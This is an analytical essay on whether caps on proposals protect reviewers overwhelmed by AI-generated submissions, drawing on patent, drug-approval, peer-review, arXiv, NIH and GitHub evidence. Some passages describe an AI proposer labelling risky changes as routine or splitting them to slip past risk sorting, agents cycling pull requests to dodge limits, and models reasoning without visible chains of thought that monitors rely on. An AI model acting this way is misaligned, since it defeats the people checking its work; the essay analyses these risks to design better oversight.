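By the time examiners reach the top grade, they have about half as much time per application as when they started, and they grant 10 to 19 percentage points more applications, against an average grant rate of 68%. They also search less for earlier inventions and less often reject applications as obvious. Such rejections take especially long because the examiner has to piece the argument together from several earlier documents.

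Frakes and Wasserman tested whether the higher grant rate lowered patent quality or only corrected for junior examiners having been too strict. They looked at inventions whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where the patent offices apply similar standards and spend more on each application. US patents from examiners with less time were less likely to have succeeded at both foreign offices, which suggests that the extra grants included weaker inventions.

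Promotion changes more than the time an examiner gets. At the two highest steps, the examiner also gains authority to sign decisions that a senior colleague previously had to review, and that alone could make grants easier. But 14.8 points of the 18.6-point rise come before those steps. Promoted examiners might still have become more confident, or keener to finish, for reasons unrelated to the time allowed. Even so, this is the strongest evidence that less time leads to more lenient review, because the rise is steady at each cut in time and holds across so many people.

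The leniency has a legal explanation: an examiner must grant a patent unless he or she can state a reason to refuse it, and a grant requires almost no justification. An examiner who runs out of time before finding a reason therefore has to grant the patent. According to Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, applicants are no more likely to appeal against rejections by hurried examiners, so the errors seem to be mostly wrongful grants. Code review has a similar asymmetry, since an approval takes one click and a refusal normally needs an explanation. Where refusing is easier, overload might instead lead checkers to reject good proposals.

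The evidence from drug regulation is more contested. Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has collected fees from drug companies and, in return, promised to decide most applications by a deadline, now ten months for ordinary drugs. *Drug Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved just before the deadlines with drugs approved at other times. In the original figures, 14% of the deadline drugs and 3% of the rest were later withdrawn for safety reasons or given a "black box" warning, the most serious kind that a label can carry.

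The FDA replied that it couldn't reproduce the study's findings. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, an FDA deputy director also said that the agency approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. But in the study, fewer than three in ten were approved then, so the two sides apparently defined "just before the deadline" differently.

Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black box warnings but maintained that the FDA's own records had also missed many. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected result as 15% of 88 deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others. The correction reduced the ratio from almost five to one to three to one. Those percentages amount to only about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few reclassified warnings could change the ratio again.

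Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the analysis over a longer period and again found more safety problems after deadline approvals. They suggest that the pressure cuts short the last stage of the review, when the agency settles the wording of the label and the plans for managing risks. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, answered that the data contained clear errors and the analysis ignored obvious confounding factors. When they corrected for both, the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in that conclusion, but the objection is reasonable. Difficult applications are more likely to use up all the available time, so drugs approved at the deadline may have been riskier from the start.

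Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoid part of this problem by comparing drug approvals by calendar month. If approvals were spread evenly, each month would have about 8% of them. December has 15% in the United States and 21% across a group of European and Asian regulators, although none of the agencies has a formal target at the end of the calendar year. Cohen and colleagues think this happens because officials want to finish pending work before the year ends. Drugs approved in these December rushes later have about 20% more reported adverse effects than drugs for the same diseases approved in the same years.

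Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others. Companies also don't seem to time risky applications for the rush, because drugs whose review was due in December had no more adverse reports than the rest. The effect also grew with the size of the rush. When December's share of the year's approvals was nine percentage points higher, each drug approved that month had about 10% more adverse reports in the United States, and the European figure was similar. This is the closest the evidence comes to directly linking an agency's load to the quality of its decisions.

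Reports of adverse effects are an imperfect measure of safety because a popular drug will collect more of them however safe it is, though the American result holds after adjusting for market size. Cohen and colleagues also note that quicker approval could benefit patients on balance if regulators are normally too cautious. Their data bear mainly on whether review gets worse, and less on whether the public is worse off as a result.

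The patent examiners had quotas, the radiologists had to keep to a pace, and the drug officials had target dates for finishing, so none of them could simply let the work wait. The evidence that overload weakens judgment therefore applies best to institutions that fix the pace of decisions, as the software company did when it set a target for merged pull requests. An institution that lets its queue grow may suffer mostly from delay.

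### Whether review recovers when load falls

A limit also depends on review recovering once fewer proposals arrive, and the evidence for that is much thinner.

Frakes and Wasserman studied examiners whose promotions reduced their examination time, but didn't study any whose time was restored. They estimate that doubling examination time would lower the Patent Office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out 'Bad Patents'* (2019). Jotwell reports their estimate that more examination time would cost $660 million a year and save more than $900 million in patent prosecution and litigation. These figures depend on added time helping about as much as lost time hurt. That is plausible for an examiner who knows what to look for but lacks the hours, and less so for one who has spent ten years learning to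 work without a thorough search.

The Patent Office lengthened its reviews once, in 2010, when it added two hours to every application. This is a weak test of whether review recovers with more time, because two hours is a small addition to an average of 19 and the change applied to all examiners at once, leaving no comparison group.

The effects of short bursts of overload seem to be temporary. The radiologists missed less at their normal speed than when they hurried, although they hadn't spent months hurrying beforehand. Drugs approved in December have more adverse reports than those approved in the rest of the year, so a rush evidently doesn't permanently worsen an agency's work. Cohen and colleagues propose that regulators smooth out the rushes, for example by capping each month's approvals at twice the average of the previous 11 months, but they don't test the proposal. It would also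 limit the regulators' output without reducing the number of applications they receive.

At the software company, the load on each reviewer never went back down, so the study can't show whether comments would have returned. The public projects on GitHub did restore some human review, since the share of agents' work that nobody reviewed fell to the ordinary level. This happened without any general cap on what agents could submit, probably because maintainers changed their practice. So a lapse in review needn't be permanent, and an institution can sometimes correct one without a limit, at least as far as having someone look at each change, whether or not they look closely.

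The test of dangerous commands suggests how much rest or fewer requests could help where habit is the problem. If either returned every user to the alertness of a new session, users would block about 17% of the dangerous commands instead of 5%, and about 83% would still run.

An organisation could test the effect of a limit by capping the number of proposals sent to some randomly chosen teams, and planting known faults in the proposals all teams review before and after the change. If the capped teams soon caught more of the faults, lack of time had been the main problem. If their catch rate rose only after months, they had probably fallen into a habit of approving. If it never rose, the limit would be holding back proposals without improving review.

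## Whether faster checking makes a limit unnecessary

Even where too many proposals make review worse, a limit is wasteful if checking could be made faster. A board that caps submissions at 100 a week turns away 900 drafts to save 100 hours of its members' time. It could instead use computers to prove that proposals are correct, have other AI systems review them, or have its members review only the risky ones and approve the rest automatically.

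Whichever it chose, checking a proposal would have to take an average of six minutes of a member's time instead of an hour, or three minutes if the volume doubled. Adding capacity only delays overload while the volume compounds, so a lasting solution has to take people out of most of the checking.

### Proofs that a computer can check

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with Anthropic's AI system Claude. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. At one line a second, a person would need about 4,700 hours to read it, or more than two years of full-time work. The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified it as correct the next day. (Mathlib is Lean's main mathematical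 library.)

Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Several independently written checking programs then accepted it, and one of them checked the whole export in less than 28 minutes, according to the log in Sutherland (2026), *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The checkers worked on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original files could not have interfered with them.

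A cap on proofs like this would protect very little. Checking programs don't tire or fall into a habit of approving, and an institution that receives more proofs can run more computers.

People still have to confirm that the proof establishes the right statement. For the Riemann hypothesis this took little work. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had already described a formal statement of the hypothesis for Mathlib, and experts had vetted it. Two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched this statement exactly. Alpöge therefore could not have worded the statement to suit the proof, as *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (KIberblick, 2026) points out.

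For most proposals, nobody else has written down beforehand what must be proved. If an AI system writes both a program and the specification that the program provably meets, the checker has to read the specification, because it may omit something the board needs. For example, payment software that refuses every payment meets the requirement that no account ever fall below zero. Formal proof can reduce the reading from a whole program to a page or two, but if thousands of specifications arrive each week, the board may still need to limit them.

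A proof checker also can't be used to determine whether anybody wants the result. KIberblick noted that nobody yet understood Alpöge's proof, although its correctness was hardly in doubt. Mathematicians who want the ideas behind it will have to study it at human speed. Someone also has to decide whether a draft rule or a change to a program is a good idea, even if it does exactly what it is described as doing.

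In *Ignore the Writing*, Kostakos (2026) proposes dividing scientific review between people and AI systems. Authors would submit a 1,500-word brief, from which people would judge whether the work was worthwhile, and an appendix of any length. AI systems would check the appendix by rerunning the code and recomputing the statistics. This would shorten each human review considerably but would not limit the number of briefs. Kostakos leaves open who would audit the AI systems.

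### AI reviewers

Few papers, plans or rules come with a formal test of correctness, so for most proposals the faster checker would be another AI system that reads and judges them. Such a system can work fast enough. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes a pilot at the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, where an AI system reviewed 22,977 papers in less than 24 hours. But each paper also received at least two human reviews, so the pilot added to human review without replacing it.

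*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) provides unusually detailed evidence on the quality of AI reviews. For the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers could open the supplementary files and source code as well as each paper.

| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
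|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro (Google) | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The last column probably makes the AI systems look better than they are, because their instructions allowed at most five criticisms per paper. Human reviewers made about nine on average and had no such reason to leave out minor ones.

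Still, the AI reviewers found real problems that people had missed. About 26% of their criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and the scientists judged 81.8% of these correct, nearly the same share as for the criticisms that did match. Some came from reading the source code, which one of the scientists admitted they don't regularly do because it takes so long.

Other criticisms were wrong in ways that only an expert or a careful reader would notice. Claude Opus 4.5 faulted an air-quality paper for not correcting a known bias, although the paper included an equation for correcting it. GPT-5.2 objected that a particle-physics paper withheld details that researchers at the CERN laboratory normally keep in-house. Because 14% to 18% of the AI criticisms were wrong, an editor has to check them before acting on them, which uses up some of the time that the AI reviewer saved.

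Newer models have since replaced all three, and the error rates may well have fallen. The study's evidence on this is mixed, because Claude Opus 4.7 scored about the same as Opus 4.5 on an automated version of the test, and GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.2.

Software companies have gone further than journals in using AI reviewers. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large multinational company in July and August 2026 for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. They found that 82% had used AI for code review, and most respondents thought it had made their reviews better (78%) and faster (68%). But those who used AI had slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of pull requests than those who didn't.

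This doesn't show that AI review is useless, because reviewers with the longest queues have the most reason to try it, and the interviews suggest that many did so for that reason. Only 1% of respondents had no experience of AI review, so the survey can't show how the company would have coped without it. But the survey is evidence against the idea that an organisation can hand out AI review tools and stop worrying about volume. 56% of respondents said that keeping up had become harder since people began writing code with AI, while 22% said it had become easier.

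One reason is that AI comments need checking too. Among developers who had seen such comments on pull requests, 89% checked whether they were valid or relevant. More than half said the AI missed something important at least half the time, so they couldn't assume that code was fine because the AI hadn't flagged a problem.

### Blind spots that AI reviewers share

AI reviews are cheap, so an institution could commission more for each proposal. How much this helps depends on whether the reviewers miss the same flaws. In the following invented example, each AI reviewer catches 80% of flaws. The middle column assumes that their misses are unrelated, and the last column assumes that one flaw in ten is a kind none of them can detect.

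| AI reviewers | Flaws missed, unrelated misses | Flaws missed, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10% |

If the reviewers' misses are unrelated, the third reviewer cuts the remaining flaws by four fifths. The third reviewer makes hardly any difference when they all share a blind spot, and the next hundred make none. A board that measured only each reviewer's individual performance could not tell whether their misses were unrelated or shared.

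Real AI reviewers seem to make many of the same criticisms. Kim and colleagues paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another review of the same paper. Two AI reviewers made the same point in about 21% of pairs, and two human reviewers in about 3%. The AI reviewers' shorter lists explain part of the gap, but their lists also appear to have been nearly identical. They averaged about four criticisms, and two identical lists of four would match in only 4 of 16 pairs, or 25%. A second human reviewer repeated only about a quarter of the first one's criticisms.

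The overlap reduces what a panel of AI reviewers can find. One AI reviewer raised 26.9% of the human reviewers' criticisms, and three together raised 46.3%. If their misses had been independent, three would have raised about 61%. Some of the shortfall may come from human criticisms so idiosyncratic that no other reviewer, human or AI, would have made them.

The three models came from three different companies, so buying from several suppliers doesn't guarantee independent opinions. Giving the models different instructions might help more, since all three had the same ones. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 47% of the developers asked about AI review had tried telling the AI reviewer to look for specific concerns, such as security or performance. Developers also considered using several passes or several agents on one pull request highly useful, though some interviewees found that the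 agents sometimes caught the same issues.

Reviewers that are all too lenient are a worse problem than reviewers that all miss the same things, because agreement among lenient reviewers looks like confirmation. Verma asked six OpenAI models to review 137 papers from a 2017 conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four of the models accepted nearly all of the papers, so an editor would have learned almost nothing from approvals by three of those four. The other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two thirds. These are old models, and Verma gave them no target acceptance rate, so stricter instructions might have produced stricter verdicts.

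Human reviewers are inconsistent. Kim and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS in which a second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. Adding reviewers averages out random disagreement but not a bias they share. Reviewers built on the same model as the proposer may also overlook mistakes that the proposer missed while drafting. This problem is different from weaker reviewers deferring to a stronger proposer, and it can arise even when the two are equally capable.

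### Sorting proposals by risk

Checkers can review some proposals more carefully than others. The board could automatically approve proposals that are low-stakes and easy to reverse, examine a random sample of them afterwards, and review all the others in full. If 930 of its 1,000 weekly proposals were low-stakes, the members could spend an hour on each of the other 70 and on each of 30 sampled ones, for a total of 100 hours without a cap on proposals.

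Some open-source software projects have regained control of their queues by having AI agents do the first sorting and much of the repair work. *PRs NOT Welcome* (MacManus, 2026) describes Vercel's toolkit AI SDK, which had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 pull requests in late June 2026. Vercel set up agents that reproduce bugs, write fixes and review them. Four weeks later, by the company's count, the agents were closing 70% to 80% of issues and writing 25% to 35% of merged pull requests. A person typically still merges the changes in such systems.

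These results support the view that limits are unnecessary, though they measure how fast the projects work, not how many faults get through. Some of the same projects have also restricted who may propose changes. Flue, a framework for building agents, in effect caps outsiders' pull requests at zero by automatically closing each one and turning it into an issue or a discussion. Its creator, Fred Schott, also created Astro, a web framework where AI triage brought a five-year backlog under control.

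Sorting by risk becomes unreliable when the proposer can influence it. If an AI system writes the description of each change, and changes that sound routine get through more easily, the system may come to describe everything as routine, even if nobody designed it to deceive. It can also divide a risky change into several steps that each look harmless. Proposals can also end up in the wrong tier by mistake. One developer told Newman and colleagues about an AI-written fix that solved the problem it was meant to solve but would have broken the way people viewed their mail nearly all of the time. The team noticed only after accepting it.

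The author's name has also become a poor guide to risk. Reviewers used to check work less closely when it came from a colleague who usually wrote sound code. Now they often can't tell how closely that colleague checked the AI's output, and one reviewer said that every pull request needs as much scrutiny as an intern's.

Sampling offers some protection. Suppose 10 of the board's 70 risky proposals slip into the low-stakes pile each week, and members still sample 30 from that pile. The chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 28% in any week and about 96% over ten weeks, so the board will probably discover that the sorting is faulty. But over those ten weeks, about 97 of the 100 misplaced proposals will have taken effect without anyone looking at them. This may be acceptable for changes to a website's wording, but not for changes to the payment system.

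The board can make the sorting harder to manipulate by relying on facts that the proposer doesn't write, such as which files a change touches or how much money it commits. A change to the payment system would then get a full review even if its description made it sound minor. The proposer could still split a large change into several small ones, and the board would have to recognise that they belong together. Some changes also become harder to reverse as other work comes to depend on them.

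Even with perfect sorting, people must still review some proposals in full, and the number of those grows with the total. If the volume doubled and the proportions stayed the same, the board would need 140 hours a week for its risky proposals alone. It might then need to cap those, but the low-stakes ones could continue without a limit.

### Who checks the AI checker

Defenders of limits can reply that a person who is accountable for a decision still has to know whether the AI checker is reliable, and that rereading everything the checker has read would save no time.

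But a person can answer for a process without repeating every step. A laboratory director tests the equipment with samples whose results are already known, rather than rerunning each blood test. The board could test an AI checker in a similar way, by giving it proposals with known flaws or by having members re-examine a random selection of the proposals it approved.

The rarer bad approvals have to be, the more spot checks the board needs. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the AI checker's approvals are flawed, members have to examine about 300 and find no flaws. At an hour each, this takes three weeks of the board's time. To be equally confident that fewer than one in a thousand are flawed, they would need about 3,000 clean checks, which would take 30 weeks. Spot checks may well be enough for ordinary decisions, but they are far too slow where a single bad approval in a thousand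 would be a disaster. The case for full review, and for a limit that makes it possible, is much stronger there.

These figures optimistically assume that members recognise every flaw they see. The board also has to test again after each new version of the AI checker or the proposer, because the new version may make new kinds of errors.

Each check may also take longer in future. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that developers typically use one advanced AI agent to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. The reasoning is useful because, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argued, models could not complete some hard tasks without writing it down. In May 2026 AISI judged that existing oversight methods still largely worked, but warned that they depended on properties that might not last.

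On 2 December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the institute in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected. In one test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without any written working. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take six minutes (*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, 2026). In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Wang, Low and colleagues also expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they grow more capable.

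Neither study measured how long people take to review a proposal. Missing reasoning makes no difference for a Lean proof, since the proof itself is open to inspection. It matters more for a plan or a design, where a checker who can't see why the proposer chose it has to work out the reasons or test the result. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 56% of developers reported extra work of this sort, saying they now spent more effort verifying that pull requests address the right problem, while 15% disagreed. If an hour's check became two hours, the board's 300 spot checks would take six weeks instead of three. A cap of 100 proposals a week would also have to fall to 50, because the board has only 100 hours a week for checking.

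## Caps on the number of proposals

A limit of roughly 100 proposals a week can mean several rules. They all limit the long-run average, but they differ in how many proposals can arrive at once and in what happens when the checkers slow down.

### Four ways to count

The simplest rule is a *fixed window*. The board allows 90 proposals per calendar week, slightly below its capacity of 100, and resets the count every Monday. It only has to track one number. But without breaking the rule, the AI system could submit 90 proposals late on Sunday and another 90 just after midnight, leaving the board with nearly two weeks of work.

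A *rolling window* prevents this. Whenever the system submits a proposal, the board counts the submissions from the previous seven days and accepts the new one only if there were fewer than 90. No seven-day period can then contain more than 90 proposals, though all 90 could still arrive within the same hour. The board has to record the time of every submission, and the system has to work out when it can next submit one.

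A *token bucket* limits the size of such bursts. The proposer's allowance builds up at a steady rate, like tokens dropping into a bucket, until it reaches a ceiling. Each submission uses up one token, and a proposer with an empty bucket has to wait for the next. If tokens arrive at a rate r and the bucket holds at most b of them, the number of submissions in any period of length t can't exceed

b + r × t.

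Suppose the board grants a system 90 tokens a week and lets it save at most 20. After four weeks of submitting nothing, the system has 20 saved tokens, not 360. It can submit at most 110 proposals in any one week and 4,700 in a year, which is barely more than 90 a week. If every review takes exactly an hour, and tokens arrive only while the board is working, no proposal waits more than about 20 working hours for its decision. If 90 proposals could arrive together, the last would wait 90 working hours.

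The board could also limit the number of proposals *open at once*. It might let the system have at most 50 awaiting a decision. At that limit, the system could submit another only after the members decided one. This works like a token bucket in which each decision returns a token.

The table compares the four rules. The last column shows the case where half of the board's members are away for ten calendar weeks, which leaves 50 hours a week for review.

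| Rule | Most submissions in any seven days | Most proposals waiting after the ten weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed window, 90 per calendar week | 180 | 400 |
| Rolling window, 90 in any seven days | 90 | 400 |
| Token bucket, 90 a week with a ceiling of 20 | 110 | 420 |
| At most 50 open at once | 50 plus the number decided | 50 |

### When the checkers' speed changes

A quota is based on a guess about how fast the board will check proposals. When half of the members are away, 90 proposals still arrive each week but the board decides only 50, so the backlog grows by 40 a week. The same happens if everyone is present but each proposal takes nearly twice as long to check. With a limit of 50 open proposals, a system that has reached the limit can submit a new proposal only when the board decides one, whatever has slowed the board down.

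The limit on open proposals also adjusts when reviews get faster. If better tools let the members review 200 proposals a week just as thoroughly, the limit lets all 200 through without a rule change, whereas the quota of 90 leaves the members idle for more than half of their time.

The limit also lets the system submit more proposals when members check them carelessly. If tired members start giving each proposal six minutes, they decide 1,000 a week, and the system can submit as many. The queue stays as short as before, but the reviews become worthless. A proposer in a hurry even has a reason to press for quick decisions, since each one makes room for another proposal, which it would not do under a quota.

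A limit on open proposals prevents a backlog, while a quota prevents a high volume even when checkers would approve the proposals with little scrutiny. An institution worried about both problems needs both caps. At the software company that doubled its output, a limit on open pull requests might have done little by itself, because reviewers could keep the queue short by approving requests without comment.

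If the board decides 100 proposals a week, a limit of 50 open proposals keeps the average time to a decision within half a week, by Little's law. A very low limit could leave checkers idle while a person prepares the next proposal, but an AI system with finished drafts can submit another within seconds of a place opening.

### Limits on each submitter and on the total

A cap can apply to each submitter or to everyone together. A per-submitter limit of k proposals, with N submitters, allows a total of

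N × k.

A cap on each submitter's proposals limits the total only if the number of submitters is also limited. If ten departments run AI systems and the board allows each department 90 proposals a week, the board could receive as many as 900 a week.

An aggregate limit of 90 bounds the total, but the board then has to decide whose proposals to consider. If it takes them in order of arrival, the fastest system can use up all 90 a second after midnight on Monday and shut out a department that writes its proposals by hand. A per-submitter limit avoids this by giving every submitter the same allowance.

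Per-submitter limits work best when a few submitters cause most of the excess. They don't help when AI tools raise many people's output from one paper a year to two, because the total doubles while everyone stays well below the limit.

Four institutions that receive proposals from outsiders have nevertheless limited how many each person can submit, perhaps because a cap on the total would mean turning away people who had submitted only once.

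| Institution | Limit | Period | Who uses up the allowance |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 2 papers, and 3 active at once | Calendar month | The person who submits |
| American Journal of Political Science | 3 manuscripts | Any twelve months | Every author |
| National Institutes of Health (US) | 6 grant applications | Calendar year | The lead investigator |
| GitHub | Each project sets its own | Open at once | Users without write access |

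### Papers and grant applications

Volunteer moderators check papers before arXiv posts them. In the past they limited unusually prolific submitters case by case, since they could easily estimate how many papers one person could write. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that AI tools have put this limit in doubt. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and only two more years to reach 40,363 in September 2026. That month's papers generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about two for every nine papers.

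arXiv introduced its cap on 1 October 2026. Boboris calls it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Gault (2026) quotes Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time. Other authors' papers can wait days or weeks as a result. arXiv also complains of thin papers and of "salami" papers, which slice one study into several publications.

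According to Avasthi (2026), who opposes the cap because it ties the pace of science to the hours of volunteers, a rejected paper counts toward the cap, but a paper that its submitter withdraws before arXiv announces it does not. Counting rejections makes sense if the cap is meant to protect moderators, because a paper takes up their time whether or not they accept it. Exempting withdrawals fits that purpose less well, because a moderator may have already spent time on a paper before it is withdrawn.

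arXiv combines a fixed window with a limit on open items, and the second partly repairs the first. Under the monthly rule alone, someone could submit two papers on 31 October and two more on 1 November. With at most three active submissions, the fourth has to wait until arXiv has dealt with one of the others.

The American Journal of Political Science's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) limits each author to three submissions in any rolling twelve-month period, though each person can ask for one extra submission per calendar year. Authors must declare that none of them has exceeded the limit, and they may not create several profiles to get round it. The editors cite a 19% rise in submissions from 2025 to 2026 and one scholar who sent the journal six manuscripts within four months.

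Which authors a cap counts matters more than the length of its time window. Five colleagues who write everything together can submit ten papers a month to arXiv by taking turns as the submitter, but only three a year to the journal, or four with an exemption.

The editors argue that the cap will rarely keep out publishable work, since they know of nobody in recent years who published more than three articles in the journal within twelve months. This evidence is not enough to show this, because the cap applies to submissions, and a selective journal rejects most of them. Suppose each manuscript has a one in ten chance of acceptance. A scholar with six manuscripts can expect to publish 0.6 articles by submitting all six, and 0.3 by submitting three. The cap halves the scholar's expected publications, even though the scholar was unlikely to publish three articles in one year. The loss is smaller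 if scholars can tell which of their manuscripts are strongest, and the editors hope that the cap will encourage them to try.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research in the United States, acted before either of them. Since 25 September 2025 it has accepted at most six applications per calendar year from each principal investigator, the scientist who leads a project. According to UCSF's *NOT-OD-25-132 NIH Announces Proposal limits for AI and Submissions*, the cap covers new applications, renewals, revisions and resubmissions, but not training grants or conference grants. An investigator who submits three applications, has all three rejected, and resubmits them with the changes reviewers suggested has therefore used up the year's allowance.

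The agency said it set the cap because some investigators had been submitting large numbers of applications, according to the University of Illinois Chicago's *NIH to Limit AI Use, Cap P.I. Grant Applications*. A post on a vendor's blog, *NIH Just Capped Grant Applications at Six Per Year* (Almeida, 2026), mentions one who submitted more than 40 in a single review cycle. Ground News' *NIH Warns Researchers to Avoid AI in Grant Applications* puts the share of applicants affected by the cap at only 1.3%.

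A limit that affects so few people can't reduce the total much unless each of them submits a very large number of applications. If the 1.3% had each been submitting ten applications a year and everyone else an average of 1.5, a cap of six would reduce the total by about 3%. The cap may still be worthwhile if it stops someone from submitting 40 or 400 in the future. But it wouldn't help reviewers much if AI tools led the other 98.7% to submit one more application each.

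### Open pull requests on GitHub

GitHub's limit applies only to the number of pull requests an outsider has open at one time. GitHub's *New repository settings for configuring pull request access* (2026) describes two blunter settings, introduced in February 2026, that let a project turn off pull requests altogether or accept them only from collaborators with write access, meaning permission to change the project directly. In June, GitHub (2026) added the limit for projects that want some outside contributions, but fewer of them. Each project can choose its own limit, and GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level* (2026) explains that since August an organisation has been able to set one limit for all its projects.

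An outsider who reaches the limit has to wait until someone merges or closes one of their open pull requests. Drafts, which their authors have marked as unfinished, don't count. GitHub's *Limiting interactions in your repository* adds that a project can exempt up to 100 trusted contributors without giving them write access. A maintainer decides whether to exempt someone once per contributor instead of once per pull request.

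Since contributors can also close their own pull requests, the limit doesn't restrict how many they open in a week. An agent could close every pull request that nobody had reviewed within a day and open another in its place. The queue would never exceed the limit, but the maintainers would see a constant stream of new items. A quota on new pull requests would prevent this, and so would counting an unreviewed pull request toward the limit for some days after the contributor closes it.

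The maintainers featured in GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* are pleased with the limits. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, a tool for installing software, says the project had long received batches of nearly identical pull requests from enthusiastic users and that AI made this worse. The limit lets Homebrew keep accepting outside contributions at a level it can handle. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT, which makes software for AI agents, says the limit has "helped us want to review pull requests again".

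Tindle's remark is some of the little evidence on whether review recovers when the load falls. It suggests that some of the harm from a flood of poor proposals is to morale, and that morale can recover quickly. But GitHub chose the testimonials to promote its own feature, and none gives counts of reviews, delays or faults before and after the limit. Other projects are still deciding whether to try the feature. Karlovská (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, suggested that the developers of GRASS, a mapping program, consider a limit of two or three open pull requests per person, and thought this might also improve the quality of submissions.

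### The month after arXiv's cap

arXiv provides the only figures on volume from before and after a cap. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that it received 42,152 submissions in October, the first month of the limit. This was a record, and 4.4% more than in September.

Submissions were already growing before the cap, so the rise doesn't show that the cap was useless. Between September 2024 and September 2026 they grew by an average of 2.8% a month. At that rate, arXiv would have received about 41,500 submissions in October, slightly fewer than it did. But growth has sped up over the past decade, and the rate just before the cap may have been higher than the two-year average. At 5% a month, arXiv would have received about 42,400, slightly more than it did. So the cap appears either to have failed or to have worked a little,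 depending on the assumed growth rate.

The calendar adds more uncertainty. October has one more day than September, so submissions per day rose by only 1.1%. However, both months had 22 weekdays in 2026, so submissions per weekday rose by the full 4.4%. October may also be a busier month in most years. arXiv's public chart of *Monthly Submissions* goes back to 1991, so readers can compare this rise with the usual change from September to October.

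Even a cap that worked perfectly might barely reduce total submissions. Suppose 600 people would each have submitted five papers in October, and the cap limited them to two each. That would remove 1,800 papers, or about 4.5% of the September total, and one or two months of ordinary growth would replace them. Most of the growth probably comes from people who stay within the cap. Nee and colleagues found that fewer than one in 200 active authors in mathematics had ten or more submissions, and even an author with ten would stay within the cap by spreading them evenly over five months.

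arXiv wanted the cap to relieve its moderators and give other authors a fair share of the moderators' time, so the total number of submissions is also the wrong measure of success. If the cap kept out 1,800 papers that would each have needed an hour of argument, and 3,600 easy ones took their place, the moderators are better off. The CERN Courier reported in July 2026 that arXiv's rejection rate was rising and that the number of papers held back for closer review was rising faster. A fall in either after October, in support tickets per paper, or in an ordinary paper's waiting time would be better evidence of success.

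arXiv could separate the cap's effect from the trend by comparing people who often submitted more than two papers a month before October with people who usually submitted one or two. If the first group's submissions fell while the second group's kept growing as before, the cap probably caused the difference. The comparison needs several months of earlier records, because people who had an unusually productive summer would have slowed down anyway. Co-authors might also submit the first group's papers for them, in which case the cap would have changed only who submits.

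A randomised trial would give stronger evidence of the cap's effects. For a few months, arXiv could apply the cap to some randomly chosen groups of regular co-authors and not to others. It would have to randomise whole groups because capped individuals could otherwise ask an uncapped colleague to submit for them. arXiv imposed the limit on everyone at once, so it has no comparison group, but it could still create one when it relaxes the limit by starting with some groups before others.

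### More identities

Someone who reaches a per-submitter limit can ask another person to submit. The journal editor who blogs as telescoper (2026) predicts that large collaborations will get around arXiv's cap by having different co-authors submit. Avasthi notes that paper mills, which produce and sell fraudulent papers, can also rotate submitters.

The evasion is fairly harmless when a collaboration does it, because the collaboration submits the papers it would have submitted anyway, and real authors answer for each of them. A paper mill that wants to submit 40 papers a month needs 20 people willing to lend their names, which may not cost much. The problem is worse with AI systems if the limit applies to each system or each account, since a copy of the system can do the work behind every new account.

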